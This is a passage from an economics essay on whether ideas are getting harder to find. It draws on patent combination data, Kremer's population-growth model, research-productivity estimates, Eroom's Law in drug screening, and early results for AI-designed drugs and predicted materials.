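Measures of new combinations also have problems. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas (2013), whose results Jones summarises, found that half of American patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and more than three quarters have done so in recent decades. Youn and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share stayed constant at 60%. The two studies presumably define technologies or combinations differently.

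The number of codes per patent affects both results. A patent with six codes is more likely than one with two to be the first with its exact set. A rising share of new sets may therefore partly reflect longer lists of codes, and a constant share may even hide a decline in novelty.

If earlier patents have joined technologies A with B, B with C and A with C, the first patent to join all three creates a new set without any new connections. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that the connections in patents have become steadily less novel since the 1950s. The number of fields in which inventors could apply them stopped growing in the 1980s.

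Inventors have also been combining more closely related technologies. Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes fall within one of the patent office's 474 broad classes. About half of all combinations were narrow before 1930, and about 30% were in the decades after the Second World War. The share began rising around 1970 and is back to about half. Combinations of closely related technologies can still be important. The patent on recombinant DNA, the basis of much of modern biotechnology, has 24 codes, and 20 of them come from one class.

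So although most patents still contain a new set of codes, there is a good case that the combinations have become less adventurous.

### Old technologies in new patents

Patent records suggest that obsolescence does not hold innovation back. Jones reports that Akcigit and his co-authors found that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Youn and colleagues likewise found little relation between the age of a technology code and how often inventors use it.

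If the typical technology is about a century old and fewer than a fifth have dropped out in that time, the loss rate is at most about 0.2% a year. In the TAP equation, a constant loss rate this low would hardly delay the explosion once the stock of technologies was large.

But a code can outlive the inventions it covers. A code for lamp filaments stays in use as long as someone patents a better filament, even if nobody has used Edison's materials for generations. Individual patents do lose influence as they age, according to earlier research on patent citations that Youn and colleagues mention. The ageing in Solé and colleagues' model may therefore be a fair description of particular designs.

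An obsolete technology reduces the number of possible later combinations only if nothing replaces it. When a better filament replaces a worse one, engineers have as many components to combine as before, and one of them has improved. The patent record suggests that it is uncommon for a technology to disappear without a successor.

There is also no sign of the slowdown that strong ageing would cause. Solé and colleagues themselves describe patent growth as accelerating, although they did not try to fit their model closely to the data. The acceleration is weak evidence because of the legal changes, but it does not support obsolescence as the main limiting factor.

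### Learning and fishing out

Fishing out leaves a more specific pattern in the records. Suppose an inventor patents a device that combines a lens, a motor and a sensor. Others learn that these parts work well together, which should encourage them to try a lens and a motor with something else. But one fewer good idea remains that uses all three parts.

Clancy looked for this pattern in American patents, using 13,517 patent classifications as components and following 10,000 sets of three. After inventors patented a set, patents that shared two of its three components became more common, and patents with all three became rarer.

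A change in demand could have produced the same pattern, for example if buyers lost interest in one product and turned to related ones. Clancy checked this with data on patent renewals. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, so renewals indicate roughly how valuable each type of patent still is. He found that changes in demand did not explain his results.

Clancy estimates that learning adds more later patents than fishing out removes. His earlier model, in *Combinatorial Innovation and Research Strategies* (2015), explains this learning by assuming that researchers don't know at first which components go together and revise their beliefs with each attempt. In the model, researchers do best if they split their effort between the ideas that look most promising and experiments that mainly teach them something.

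Learning could therefore prevent fishing out from slowing innovation, but only if inventors keep making new connections. Clancy studied patents from 1926 to 2009 and estimated how many later patent applications each one leads to. This number has generally fallen since the 1940s. His estimates are consistent with fields running out of ideas unless inventors make novel connections, and the connections they make have become less novel since the 1950s.

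Fishing out thus appears to be real but local. As one exact combination becomes exhausted, its neighbours become more attractive. The models in the previous section, in which researchers draw from one fixed distribution, leave out these neighbours.

### Drugs made from known parts

Patent codes identify an invention's ingredients only roughly, but chemists can list the parts of a drug exactly. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) used functional groups as these parts. Functional groups are clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves in the body. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has two of them attached to a ring of carbon atoms.

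His data cover 310 firms and their 13,786 anti-allergic drugs, most of which never reached the market. Together, the drugs contain 1,044 functional groups. He calls a drug novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug had, and a combination if it joins known groups that the firm had never used together. The rest are refinements, in which a firm puts one of its own earlier combinations on a different carbon frame.

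Between 1990 and 2010 the share of novel drugs fell from 20% to 8%, and the share of combinations rose from 68% to 82%. Over the whole period, 79% of the drugs were combinations. If only combinations new to the entire market count, the figure is 65%.

The decline in novelty may be somewhat exaggerated because records before 1985 are thin. A group that chemists had already used in the 1970s could look new in 1990. Teng starts in 1990 to reduce this problem, but cannot remove it completely.

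The number of new drugs did not rise with the number of possible combinations. The average drug contains about five groups, and 1,044 groups can form about ten trillion sets of five. Firms patented about 700 drugs a year in the early 1990s, but about 530 a year from 2006 to 2010.

A firm's existing knowledge seems to affect how much it invents. A firm whose earlier drugs contained 10% more functional groups patented about 9% more new drugs over the next five years, after Teng allowed for how many drugs it had patented before. Firms with little experience tended to borrow groups from others, while experienced firms mostly recombined their own. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a novel group drew a stronger stock market response and more citations.

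Teng builds these patterns into a growth model. As known groups accumulate, firms looking for new ones more often find groups that others have already discovered, but firms also have more groups to combine. If firms in the model could not recombine groups, growth would fall by 80% at first and eventually to zero. Subsidies for novel drugs raise growth temporarily, while subsidies for combinations raise it permanently.

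The findings about novelty and recombination are more convincing than this forecast. In the data, combinations replaced novel drugs, but the total number of drugs was flat at best over twenty years. Whether recombination can sustain growth depends on how much each new drug improves on the old ones, which a count of drugs does not measure.

### Patents per research dollar

If ideas were getting harder to find across the economy, firms should get fewer patents per dollar of research spending. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this by linking patents to confidential census records for all American firms with employees. They found that patents per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017.

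Earlier researchers may have missed this because they mostly studied manufacturers or publicly traded firms. Among publicly traded firms, patents per research dollar did fall. But manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, by the text-based measure, dropped from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, as firms in information and professional services produced a larger share.

Patents also became more responsive to research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. Fort and colleagues found that the response was generally flat or rising when they used payroll instead of research spending, or citations and breakthroughs instead of all patents.

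Patent law could again explain part of this, because if patents have become easier to get, firms will get more of them for the same money. But then the average patent should be worth less, and the link between patents and growth should have weakened. Fort and colleagues found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was at least as strong in later years as in earlier ones.

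The fairly steady link fits small ideas, which each add a fixed amount to productivity, better than large ones, which each add a fixed percentage. A 10% larger stock of small ideas always goes with about the same percentage gain in productivity, whereas a 10% larger stock of large ideas should bring a bigger percentage gain as the stock grows. This is only suggestive, because a firm may also grow by taking customers from its rivals, and the estimates do not prove that patents cause growth.

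Fort and colleagues conclude that growth has become harder to find but ideas have not. Firms' own patents predict steady growth throughout, but other factors reduce growth after 2002. The researchers suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. That would fit Clancy's finding that each patent leads to fewer later patents, although he says the decline began in the 1940s.

The study is strong evidence against simple fishing out, at least for patents since the 1970s. But as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, patents cover only some ideas, and the ideas that firms don't patent may have become harder to find.

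### Missing failures

Patent records omit many useful inventions. Inventors may never patent small improvements such as Romer's shared coffee-cup lid, and firms may keep new processes secret. Patent codes also undercount an invention's ingredients because they cover only the technologies that make it new.

The missing failures matter more for measuring the hit rate. Suppose one laboratory tests 1,000 recipes and 1% work, while another tests a million and one in 100,000 works. Each has ten inventions to patent, so their patent records would look the same, even though the first laboratory needs faster tests and the second needs a better way to choose what to test.

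Patent records do not show why a combination has never been patented, or whether inventors tried it repeatedly and failed. Youn and colleagues suggest that nobody has patented an espresso-making toothbrush because it would not be very useful. But inventors may have passed over other combinations because they lacked the skills, worked in separate professions or never thought of them.

Even detailed drug data omit many failed molecules. Teng notes that drug companies may screen up to millions of molecules to find candidates, and that few survive this first stage. Firms usually patent the survivors before clinical trials begin, so his data include many drugs that failed later. But molecules that fail the first screening often never appear in public records, so nobody can work out from the 13,786 drugs in his data how many molecules chemists tested to find them.

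## Long-run records of growth, population and research effort

Patent records count inventions but not the effort behind them. For earlier times, economists measure that effort by the size of the population, since anyone alive might have had an idea. For the twentieth century, they count paid researchers. By these counts, the steady growth since 1870 looks unusual, because growth had been accelerating for thousands of years before then and has since stayed steady only while the number of researchers multiplied.

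### Growth before 1800

Average world income hardly rose before the Industrial Revolution. In 1990 prices, *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* puts it between 450 and 700 dollars a year for most of history, about 870 dollars in 1870 and over 7,600 dollars in 2008. Technology did improve before 1800, but the extra food it produced supported more people instead of making each person richer. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described the mechanism in 1798. Population is therefore a better guide to early technology than income is.

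*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses population estimates that go back a million years. The table shows some of them, with the average yearly growth rate up to the next date in the data. The last column shows the growth rate if each billion people adds 0.524 percentage points, Kremer's main estimate.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.524 points per billion people |
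|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Population growth was irregular. It slowed as the Roman Empire declined, and the Mongol conquests and the Black Death reduced the world's population between 1200 and 1400. Over long periods before the twentieth century, though, the growth rate clearly rose with the number of people, so growth was faster than exponential, as in the blow-up row of the first table of growth types.

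### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer explains the acceleration with two assumptions. One is that everybody has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and technology grows twice as fast:

growth of technology = c · p

Here p is the population and c measures how inventive the average person is.

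The other assumption is Malthusian. When technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person is back at its old level. If land accounts for a third of output, a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports about 33% more people, because the additional people also work the land. Population then grows three times as fast as technology:

growth of population = 3c · p

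More people have more ideas that make it possible to feed more people, who then have still more ideas. In this model, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so population becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960, in what Kremer presumes was a joke, three electrical engineers fitted a similar equation to past population and calculated that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026.

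This process involves no combinations. Growth would still accelerate if people invented everything from scratch, as long as better technology produced more inventors.

### Why the acceleration ended

In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts to new technology immediately. In reality, there is a limit to how fast population can grow. While technology improved slowly, population kept up and income per person stayed low. Once technology grew faster than population could, income per person began to rise.

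When incomes were low, a little more money meant that more children survived, but as incomes rose further, parents had fewer children. Kremer suggests this may be because higher wages meant that parents, especially women, gave up more income when they spent time raising children, and because people stayed in education for longer. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. For today's population of more than eight billion, the last column of the table would put growth above 4% a year, but it is below 1%.

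Ideas now made people richer without increasing the population, so the feedback between population and ideas ended, which helps explain why growth is steady. To allow for ideas becoming easier or harder to find, Kremer borrows an equation from an early paper by Charles Jones, in which the yearly improvement in technology A is proportional to p^λ · A^φ, where p is population. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/(1 − φ), a formula Agrawal and colleagues also use.

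Kremer looks for exponents that fit both the long acceleration and modern growth. With technology growing by 2% a year and population by 1%, he gets a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2. A λ above 1 means that each person is more inventive in a larger population, perhaps because people can specialise and exchange ideas. A single equation can therefore produce accelerating growth while population responds to technology, and steady growth once population stops responding.

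### Was an industrial revolution inevitable?

In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman explain the acceleration differently. They argue that people have modified and combined goods in the same way since they first made composite tools, about 300,000 years ago. The number of goods grew slowly for a very long time and then exploded, as in the TAP equation. The model explains this takeoff without a special cause such as England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 or the Protestant work ethic. Koppl and his co-authors call their theory "deflationary" because in it the takeoff was certain to happen, and happened in England around 1800 largely by accident.

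They recognise that rulers can discourage invention, and retell a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. After confirming that nobody else knew the secret, the emperor had the craftsman killed, because the new material would have made gold worthless. In the model, such theft lowers the probability that a combination succeeds, which delays the takeoff but cannot prevent it.

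However, the delay can be very long. In this equation, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of success. If the wait was 300,000 years, a probability 1% lower would have postponed the takeoff by about 3,000 years. Most historians are asking about this timing, and the special causes that Koppl and his co-authors want to do without could determine whether an industrial revolution comes in 1800 or in 4800.

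The certainty of an explosion also depends on ignoring losses. Koppl and his co-authors model only the net increase in goods, which is never negative. Steel and colleagues proved that a similar process with losses may die out instead of exploding. Some societies did lose technologies. Tasmanians, for example, once made bone tools and later stopped.

### Fitting a curve that is flat and then steep

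Both explanations produce a long flat line followed by a steep rise, and both match the record fairly well. But the match is weak evidence for either, partly because the record is thin. The main data on world output before modern times rest largely on population estimates. According to Hanson (2000), the economic historian Brad DeLong found a linear relation between population growth and income per person that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950. DeLong used this relation to estimate earlier output from the same population figures Kremer had used.

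Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones's population atlas, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). A model that fits early population, DeLong's output and Maddison's data has therefore passed roughly one independent test rather than three.

Much of the combinatorial model's fit also comes from its input data. Koppl and his co-authors chose their parameters to match world output from AD 1 to 2015, but they took population from historical estimates. Population rose more than fortyfold over that period, while income per person rose perhaps 11- to 17-fold, so most of the rise in output comes from population growth, which they didn't try to explain. They also say that their model does not account for the later fall in birth rates.

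Many other curves would also fit. Kremer admits that an exponential function of the calendar year, with the right constant, can replace population as the explanatory variable in his regressions. He also shows that population data cannot distinguish his theory from one in which technology accelerates by itself. Even if people had no effect on invention, population growth would still be proportional to population if φ were about 4.

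That alternative is almost exactly the combinatorial model. Koppl and his co-authors let people combine up to four goods. With 50 goods, as in one of their simulations, groups of four supply 85% of the new goods. The number of groups of four rises roughly with the fourth power of the number of goods, so φ is about 4.

Modern growth rates distinguish the two theories. With a φ of 4, each doubling of technology multiplies its growth rate by eight, so an economy growing at 2% would soon grow at 16%. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, and certainly didn't rise by more than another 1.5 points in the twentieth. He concludes that φ cannot be above 1.

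The combinatorial theory could still hold if φ fell in recent times, and Kremer concedes that the data can't exclude this. But the theory would then need a second limiting factor to explain why φ fell, such as a shortage of people to test the combinations. Kremer's theory needs only the fall in birth rates to explain the twentieth century.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer also compares isolated regions to test whether technology grows with population or by itself. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. The four regions started with similar technology, but the larger ones had more people. If people produce ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

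Kremer set the model to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500 and calculated what the other densities should then have been.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and could not make fire. If technology had nothing to do with size, the chance of the two rankings matching would be 1 in 24.

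The numbers fit less well than the order of the regions. The calculation gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It also requires each billion people to add 3.35 percentage points to yearly growth, over six times the estimate from world population. There are only four regions to compare, and they differed in more than population. A larger continent also has more kinds of plants, animals and minerals to combine, so the combinatorial theory would predict the same order. Tasmania is harder for that theory to explain, because its people began with the mainland's tools and ended up with fewer. A population of a few thousand may have been too small to keep every skill alive.

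The prehistoric evidence therefore favours population as a cause of innovation, though not strongly. The case rests more on the twentieth century, when technological growth did not explode even though there were more ingredients to combine than ever.

### Research productivity and the computer chip

For recent decades, economists can count researchers instead of whole populations. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

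growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the percentage growth per researcher. The effective number of researchers, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains, is total research spending divided by the average cost of a skilled worker. If a skilled worker costs $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on staff and equipment has 10,000 effective researchers, however many people it employs.

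Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. If 1,000 effective researchers achieved this in 1971, each contributed 0.041 percentage points of growth. Bloom and colleagues find that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers, so 18,000 would contribute only 0.0023 points each. Over the roughly four decades they studied, research productivity in chips halved about every ten years.

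The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady percentage rate, as American income did, because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Progress was becoming harder, but this doesn't show in the transistor counts alone.

Bloom and colleagues also find that research productivity has fallen across the whole American economy, by about 5% a year since the 1930s. This is more serious than a decline in one product, which researchers might make up for by moving on to something new. At that rate, productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace. A century of steady growth would require about 200 times as many effective researchers at the end as at the beginning.

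Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on how one measures research output. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. In absolute terms, chip researchers have become far more productive. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. It took 18 times as many researchers, so each one added about 160,000 times as many transistors. Percentages are still the right measure for explaining the 2% line, which is itself a percentage, but a fall in research productivity measured this way doesn't mean that each researcher has fewer ideas.

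### How more researchers kept growth steady

Growth can stay constant while research gets harder if the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate. EIG reports that inventors' share of the United States workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020. The workforce itself grew by about half, so the number of inventors rose roughly sixfold. Under the 13-year rule, constant growth would have required an eightfold increase over those 40 years, so one would expect a somewhat lower growth rate at the end.

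The share of inventors cannot keep quadrupling. Once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, unless other countries add more researchers. The next table shows what would happen if growth started at 2% and research productivity kept falling by 2.65% for every 1% rise in technology.

| Growth in the number of researchers | Economic growth after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
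|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% a year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3% a year | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% a year | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| None | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

On the same assumptions, if the number of researchers shrank by 1% a year, technology would eventually level off at about twice as good as it is today. The formula behind these figures may not hold over such long periods, but it shows how heavily past growth may have relied on a rising number of researchers, which can't continue forever.

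These figures are more pessimistic than Kremer's φ of 0.4, which implies that research productivity falls by only 0.6% for every 1% rise in technology. Much of the gap arises because Kremer counts the whole population as the input, which has grown slowly in rich countries, while Bloom and colleagues count research effort, which has grown much faster. A country can increase its research much faster than its population for decades, but not for centuries, so Kremer's figure may be misleading for the recent past, and Bloom and colleagues' figures may be misleading for the distant future.

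### Are ideas the problem?

Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues about the cause. In their census data, firms now get more patents per research dollar, and patents are still as closely linked to a firm's growth as before. According to EIG, the fall has been in the part of growth that all firms share in a given year, whatever their own ideas.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. At the rate of decline Bloom and colleagues estimate, research productivity falls to an eighth of its initial level in 39 years, while income growing at 2% a year slightly more than doubles. If every researcher kept finding the same number of ideas, and each idea added a fixed amount to output, research productivity would therefore fall by about half, leaving a roughly fourfold decline to explain.

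A fall in patents per researcher cannot explain why growth has not been faster. Skilled workers' pay has risen faster than prices, so if patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose, patents per effective researcher must have risen even more. Either the typical patent has become less valuable to the economy, or something outside research is holding growth down.

EIG suggests several possible sources of such a drag. Ideas may spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest. A slower-growing labour force has meant fewer new companies. Large firms may use political connections to keep competitors out, and Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti found that market leaders are much more likely to have such connections and much less likely to innovate. Federal regulation seems a less likely source, since Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that it cannot by itself explain why the economy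 has become less dynamic.

However, dividing growth into shared and individual parts cannot settle the matter. When a firm invents something, other firms learn from it, and this benefit counts as shared growth. If new ideas have become less useful to other inventors, shared growth falls even though each firm's own research works as well as ever. Economists would call this a diffusion problem if rivals can't get the ideas, and fishing out if the ideas offer less to build on. The results of Fort and colleagues are strong evidence that firms still profit from research, but weaker evidence about the research productivity of the whole economy.

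### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has a third explanation. As knowledge accumulates, people need longer to learn enough to add to it. He calls this the burden of knowledge, and finds that American inventors have been getting older at their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. On this explanation, good ideas may be as plentiful as ever, but each inventor has to learn more before finding one, or work with others who know the rest.

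This would lower research productivity in two ways. If training takes five years longer, a 40-year career shrinks to 35, a loss of one eighth. If a project that once needed two people needs four, output per person halves. Together, these would cut output per researcher by a little more than half. Even with these generous numbers, the burden would explain only part of an eightfold decline. The loss would be smaller if larger teams produced better inventions.

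This explanation and fishing out call for different remedies. Better textbooks, search tools or machines trained on the literature, including AI, would lighten the burden of knowledge. They would help much less if the best ideas had already been found.

### How loosely innovation follows population

If people are the limiting factor, one might expect most innovation to come from where most people live. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* with a new dataset of 54,079 innovations, ranging from prehistoric hunting weapons to inventions from the end of the twentieth century. They used language models to find articles about technological innovations in the English Wikipedia and to record when and where each innovation first worked.

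Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time produced half of the world's innovations with less than 10% of its people. The leaders changed slowly, from Britain during the Industrial Revolution to the United States by the early twentieth century. Across 17 rich countries since 1870, population and income explain little of the difference in innovations per person. Countries with large stock markets had more innovations per person, while bank lending made no clear difference.

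The English Wikipedia might favour English-speaking countries. Buera and colleagues compared their counts of Wikipedia innovations with patents from recent decades and found that Britain had about as many innovations per patent as France, Germany and Italy. The United States had more, though Italy and the Netherlands sometimes exceeded it. This is reassuring for the late twentieth century, but Wikipedia's editors may still know less about, say, medieval China.

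The concentration is consistent with Kremer's argument, because he never claimed that populous countries should be more inventive or richer. His example is Belgium, which is rich because it uses technology from everywhere. The new data support this, since Japan's income per person grew about elevenfold and China's about sixfold in the second half of the twentieth century, although both countries produced few innovations. Buera and colleagues attribute most of the modern gap in output between countries to barriers that delay the adoption of foreign technology.

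The data contradict the assumption that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Innovations per person have risen enormously over the long run, and they differ widely even between equally rich countries. Some of that rise may reflect better records of recent inventions, but innovations per person kept rising in the United States for two centuries while they stagnated in Britain. Innovation is evidently limited more by how many people have the education, money and contacts to invent than by the size of the population.

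That leaves room for growth even if the world's population stops rising. If a tenth of humanity makes half of all innovations, and everyone else became as inventive, there would be five times as many innovations. At the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, that would make up for about 30 years of falling research productivity. But it might be hard to achieve. Buera and colleagues find that mathematics and literature are about as unevenly spread as innovation, although neither needs laboratories or is patented. They suspect that creative people do better work near one another.

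## Fields where one step of research became cheap

Patent records leave out failures, so they can't show whether inventors lack good combinations or cheap ways of testing them. Fields in which one step of research suddenly became much cheaper provide more direct evidence. If that step was the limiting factor, finished results should have risen roughly in proportion. If they rose much less, something else limited them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, warn that results may rise much less because a bottleneck at any stage can limit the whole of research.

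### Drugs before AI

Drug companies make large numbers of molecules, test them in the laboratory, and take the most promising into animal studies and then clinical trials. The early steps became far cheaper long before AI. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that new chemical methods in the 1980s and 1990s increased the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times. High-throughput screening, in which machines test libraries of molecules against a protein, became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

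Inflation-adjusted research spending per approved drug nevertheless rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's Law, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's Law backwards.

Part of the explanation is that screening was never the main expense. If making and screening molecules accounts for a tenth of a drug's cost, doing both for free saves only a tenth. Most of the money goes into candidates that fail later, so cheap screening could save a lot only by picking candidates that fail less often. But candidates are now more likely to fail in clinical trials than they were in the 1970s.

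### More molecules or a better test

Scannell and Bosley built a model to show how this could happen. Each candidate has a true quality, which only trials in people reveal, and a score on a laboratory test. Both follow a bell curve. The correlation between them measures how well the test predicts the outcome in people, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose that one candidate in 100 would succeed in people, and that a company takes the best-scoring candidate in every 1,000 into trials. The test has a correlation of 0.4. The chance of success then follows in four steps, with all distances in standard deviations:

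1. The top thousandth of candidates score 3.37 above the average.
2. Their true quality is therefore 0.4 × 3.37 = 1.35 above the average.
3. Success requires a quality of 2.33, the level that one candidate in 100 reaches, so the typical selected candidate falls short by 0.98.
4. True quality varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.92. A candidate must therefore beat its prediction by 0.98/0.92 = 1.07 standard deviations, and about 14% do.

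If the company screens ten times as many molecules and takes only the best in 10,000, the average score rises from 3.37 to 3.96 and the chance of success to 21%. If it instead keeps screening 1,000 but raises the correlation to 0.5, the chance is 23%. The table shows the share of selected candidates that succeed, calculated from Scannell and Bosley's equations.

| Molecules screened per candidate | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
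|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 23% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 35% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 28% | 46% | 67% |

If a company screens ten times as many molecules but the correlation of its test drops from 0.5 to 0.4, its success rate falls slightly, from 23% to 21%. With a very poor test, at a correlation of 0.1, screening a hundred times as many molecules raises the success rate only from 2.3% to 3.0%, while raising the correlation to 0.2 would bring it to 4.6%.

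More screening helps so little because the scores have a thin tail. The best of 10,000 molecules scores only slightly higher than the best of 1,000, and much of that small gain is lost because the score is a poor guide to quality. In the growth models, researchers learn a recipe's true productivity when they test it, but a real test often only predicts the result of a later, more expensive one.

Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With one test that has a correlation of 0.9, researchers must screen 14 candidates for every good one they find. With two tests at 0.7 they must screen 33, and with three at 0.6 they must screen 70. The single test also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates.

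Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests became less accurate, even as biology advanced, because the industry had used up its good ones. When a laboratory model predicts patients' responses well, researchers soon find effective treatments with it and move on. The diseases that remain are those without a good model, and researchers keep using bad ones because they have nothing better. Scannell and Bosley also note that doctors in the mid-twentieth century often tried new substances directly on patients. They tested few substances, but a patient's response predicts other patients' responses far better than a protein in a dish does.

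This hypothesis is plausible but hard to check. To measure a test's correlation properly, companies would have to give people many molecules that the test had rejected. The bell curves are also an assumption, though Scannell and Bosley often found similar results with other distributions. Other causes, such as competition from older drugs, may have contributed to the decline. A new blood-pressure drug must improve on cheap ones that already work, just as each new technique in Kortum's model must beat the best one so far.

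Approvals have increased since about 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute this to better tests for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, which fits their argument. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the long decline ended around 2010.

Nobody knows what would have happened in the drug industry without cheaper screening, and the decline might have been even steeper. But the industry's history shows that a huge fall in the cost of one step is not enough to make finished drugs cheaper.

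### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

AI could help drug companies in both of the ways in the table. It can propose and examine more molecules (moving down a column), or better predict which ones will work (moving to the right). Trial results help to tell these apart, because only better predictions can raise the success rate by much.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counts the results up to 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate of roughly half. In phase II, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

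The phase II result is based on only ten molecules, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The companies that use AI may also have picked easier targets than other companies, so even the good phase I result does not prove that AI caused it. If AI did cause it, AI has probably become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. But whether blocking a particular protein cures a disease depends on biology that a molecule's structure doesn't reveal.

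Evidence on drugs developed with AI arrives slowly. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a phase II trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. Unlike the comparison of success rates, this trial assigned patients to treatments at random, so it supports a causal claim about the drug. But it had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger trial is needed to show whether the effect is real and lasts.

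AI has made it cheap to design molecules, and the bottleneck is now testing them in people. According to Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, this takes more than ten years and costs about $2 billion per drug. If AI improves only the phase I success rate, companies need fewer phase I trials, which are the smallest and cheapest, but as many phase II and III trials per approved drug as before.

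### Predicted materials

The gap between candidates and results is even wider in materials science. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues used an AI system, GNoME, to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures. They expected about 381,000 to be stable enough not to break down into other known materials. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, or roughly one for every 500 expected to be stable.

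Those 736 materials are good evidence that the predictions can be right, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. A stable crystal is also only a potential ingredient until somebody finds a use for it. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists who examined the predictions, found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

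Making the crystals is much slower than predicting them. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, was meant to speed this up. It chooses a recipe, mixes and heats the powders, and identifies the product from the way it scatters X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted, in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable crystals.

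The more serious problem was identifying the products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that its software had often misread the X-ray patterns. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements often share positions at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials of this kind. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples more carefully.

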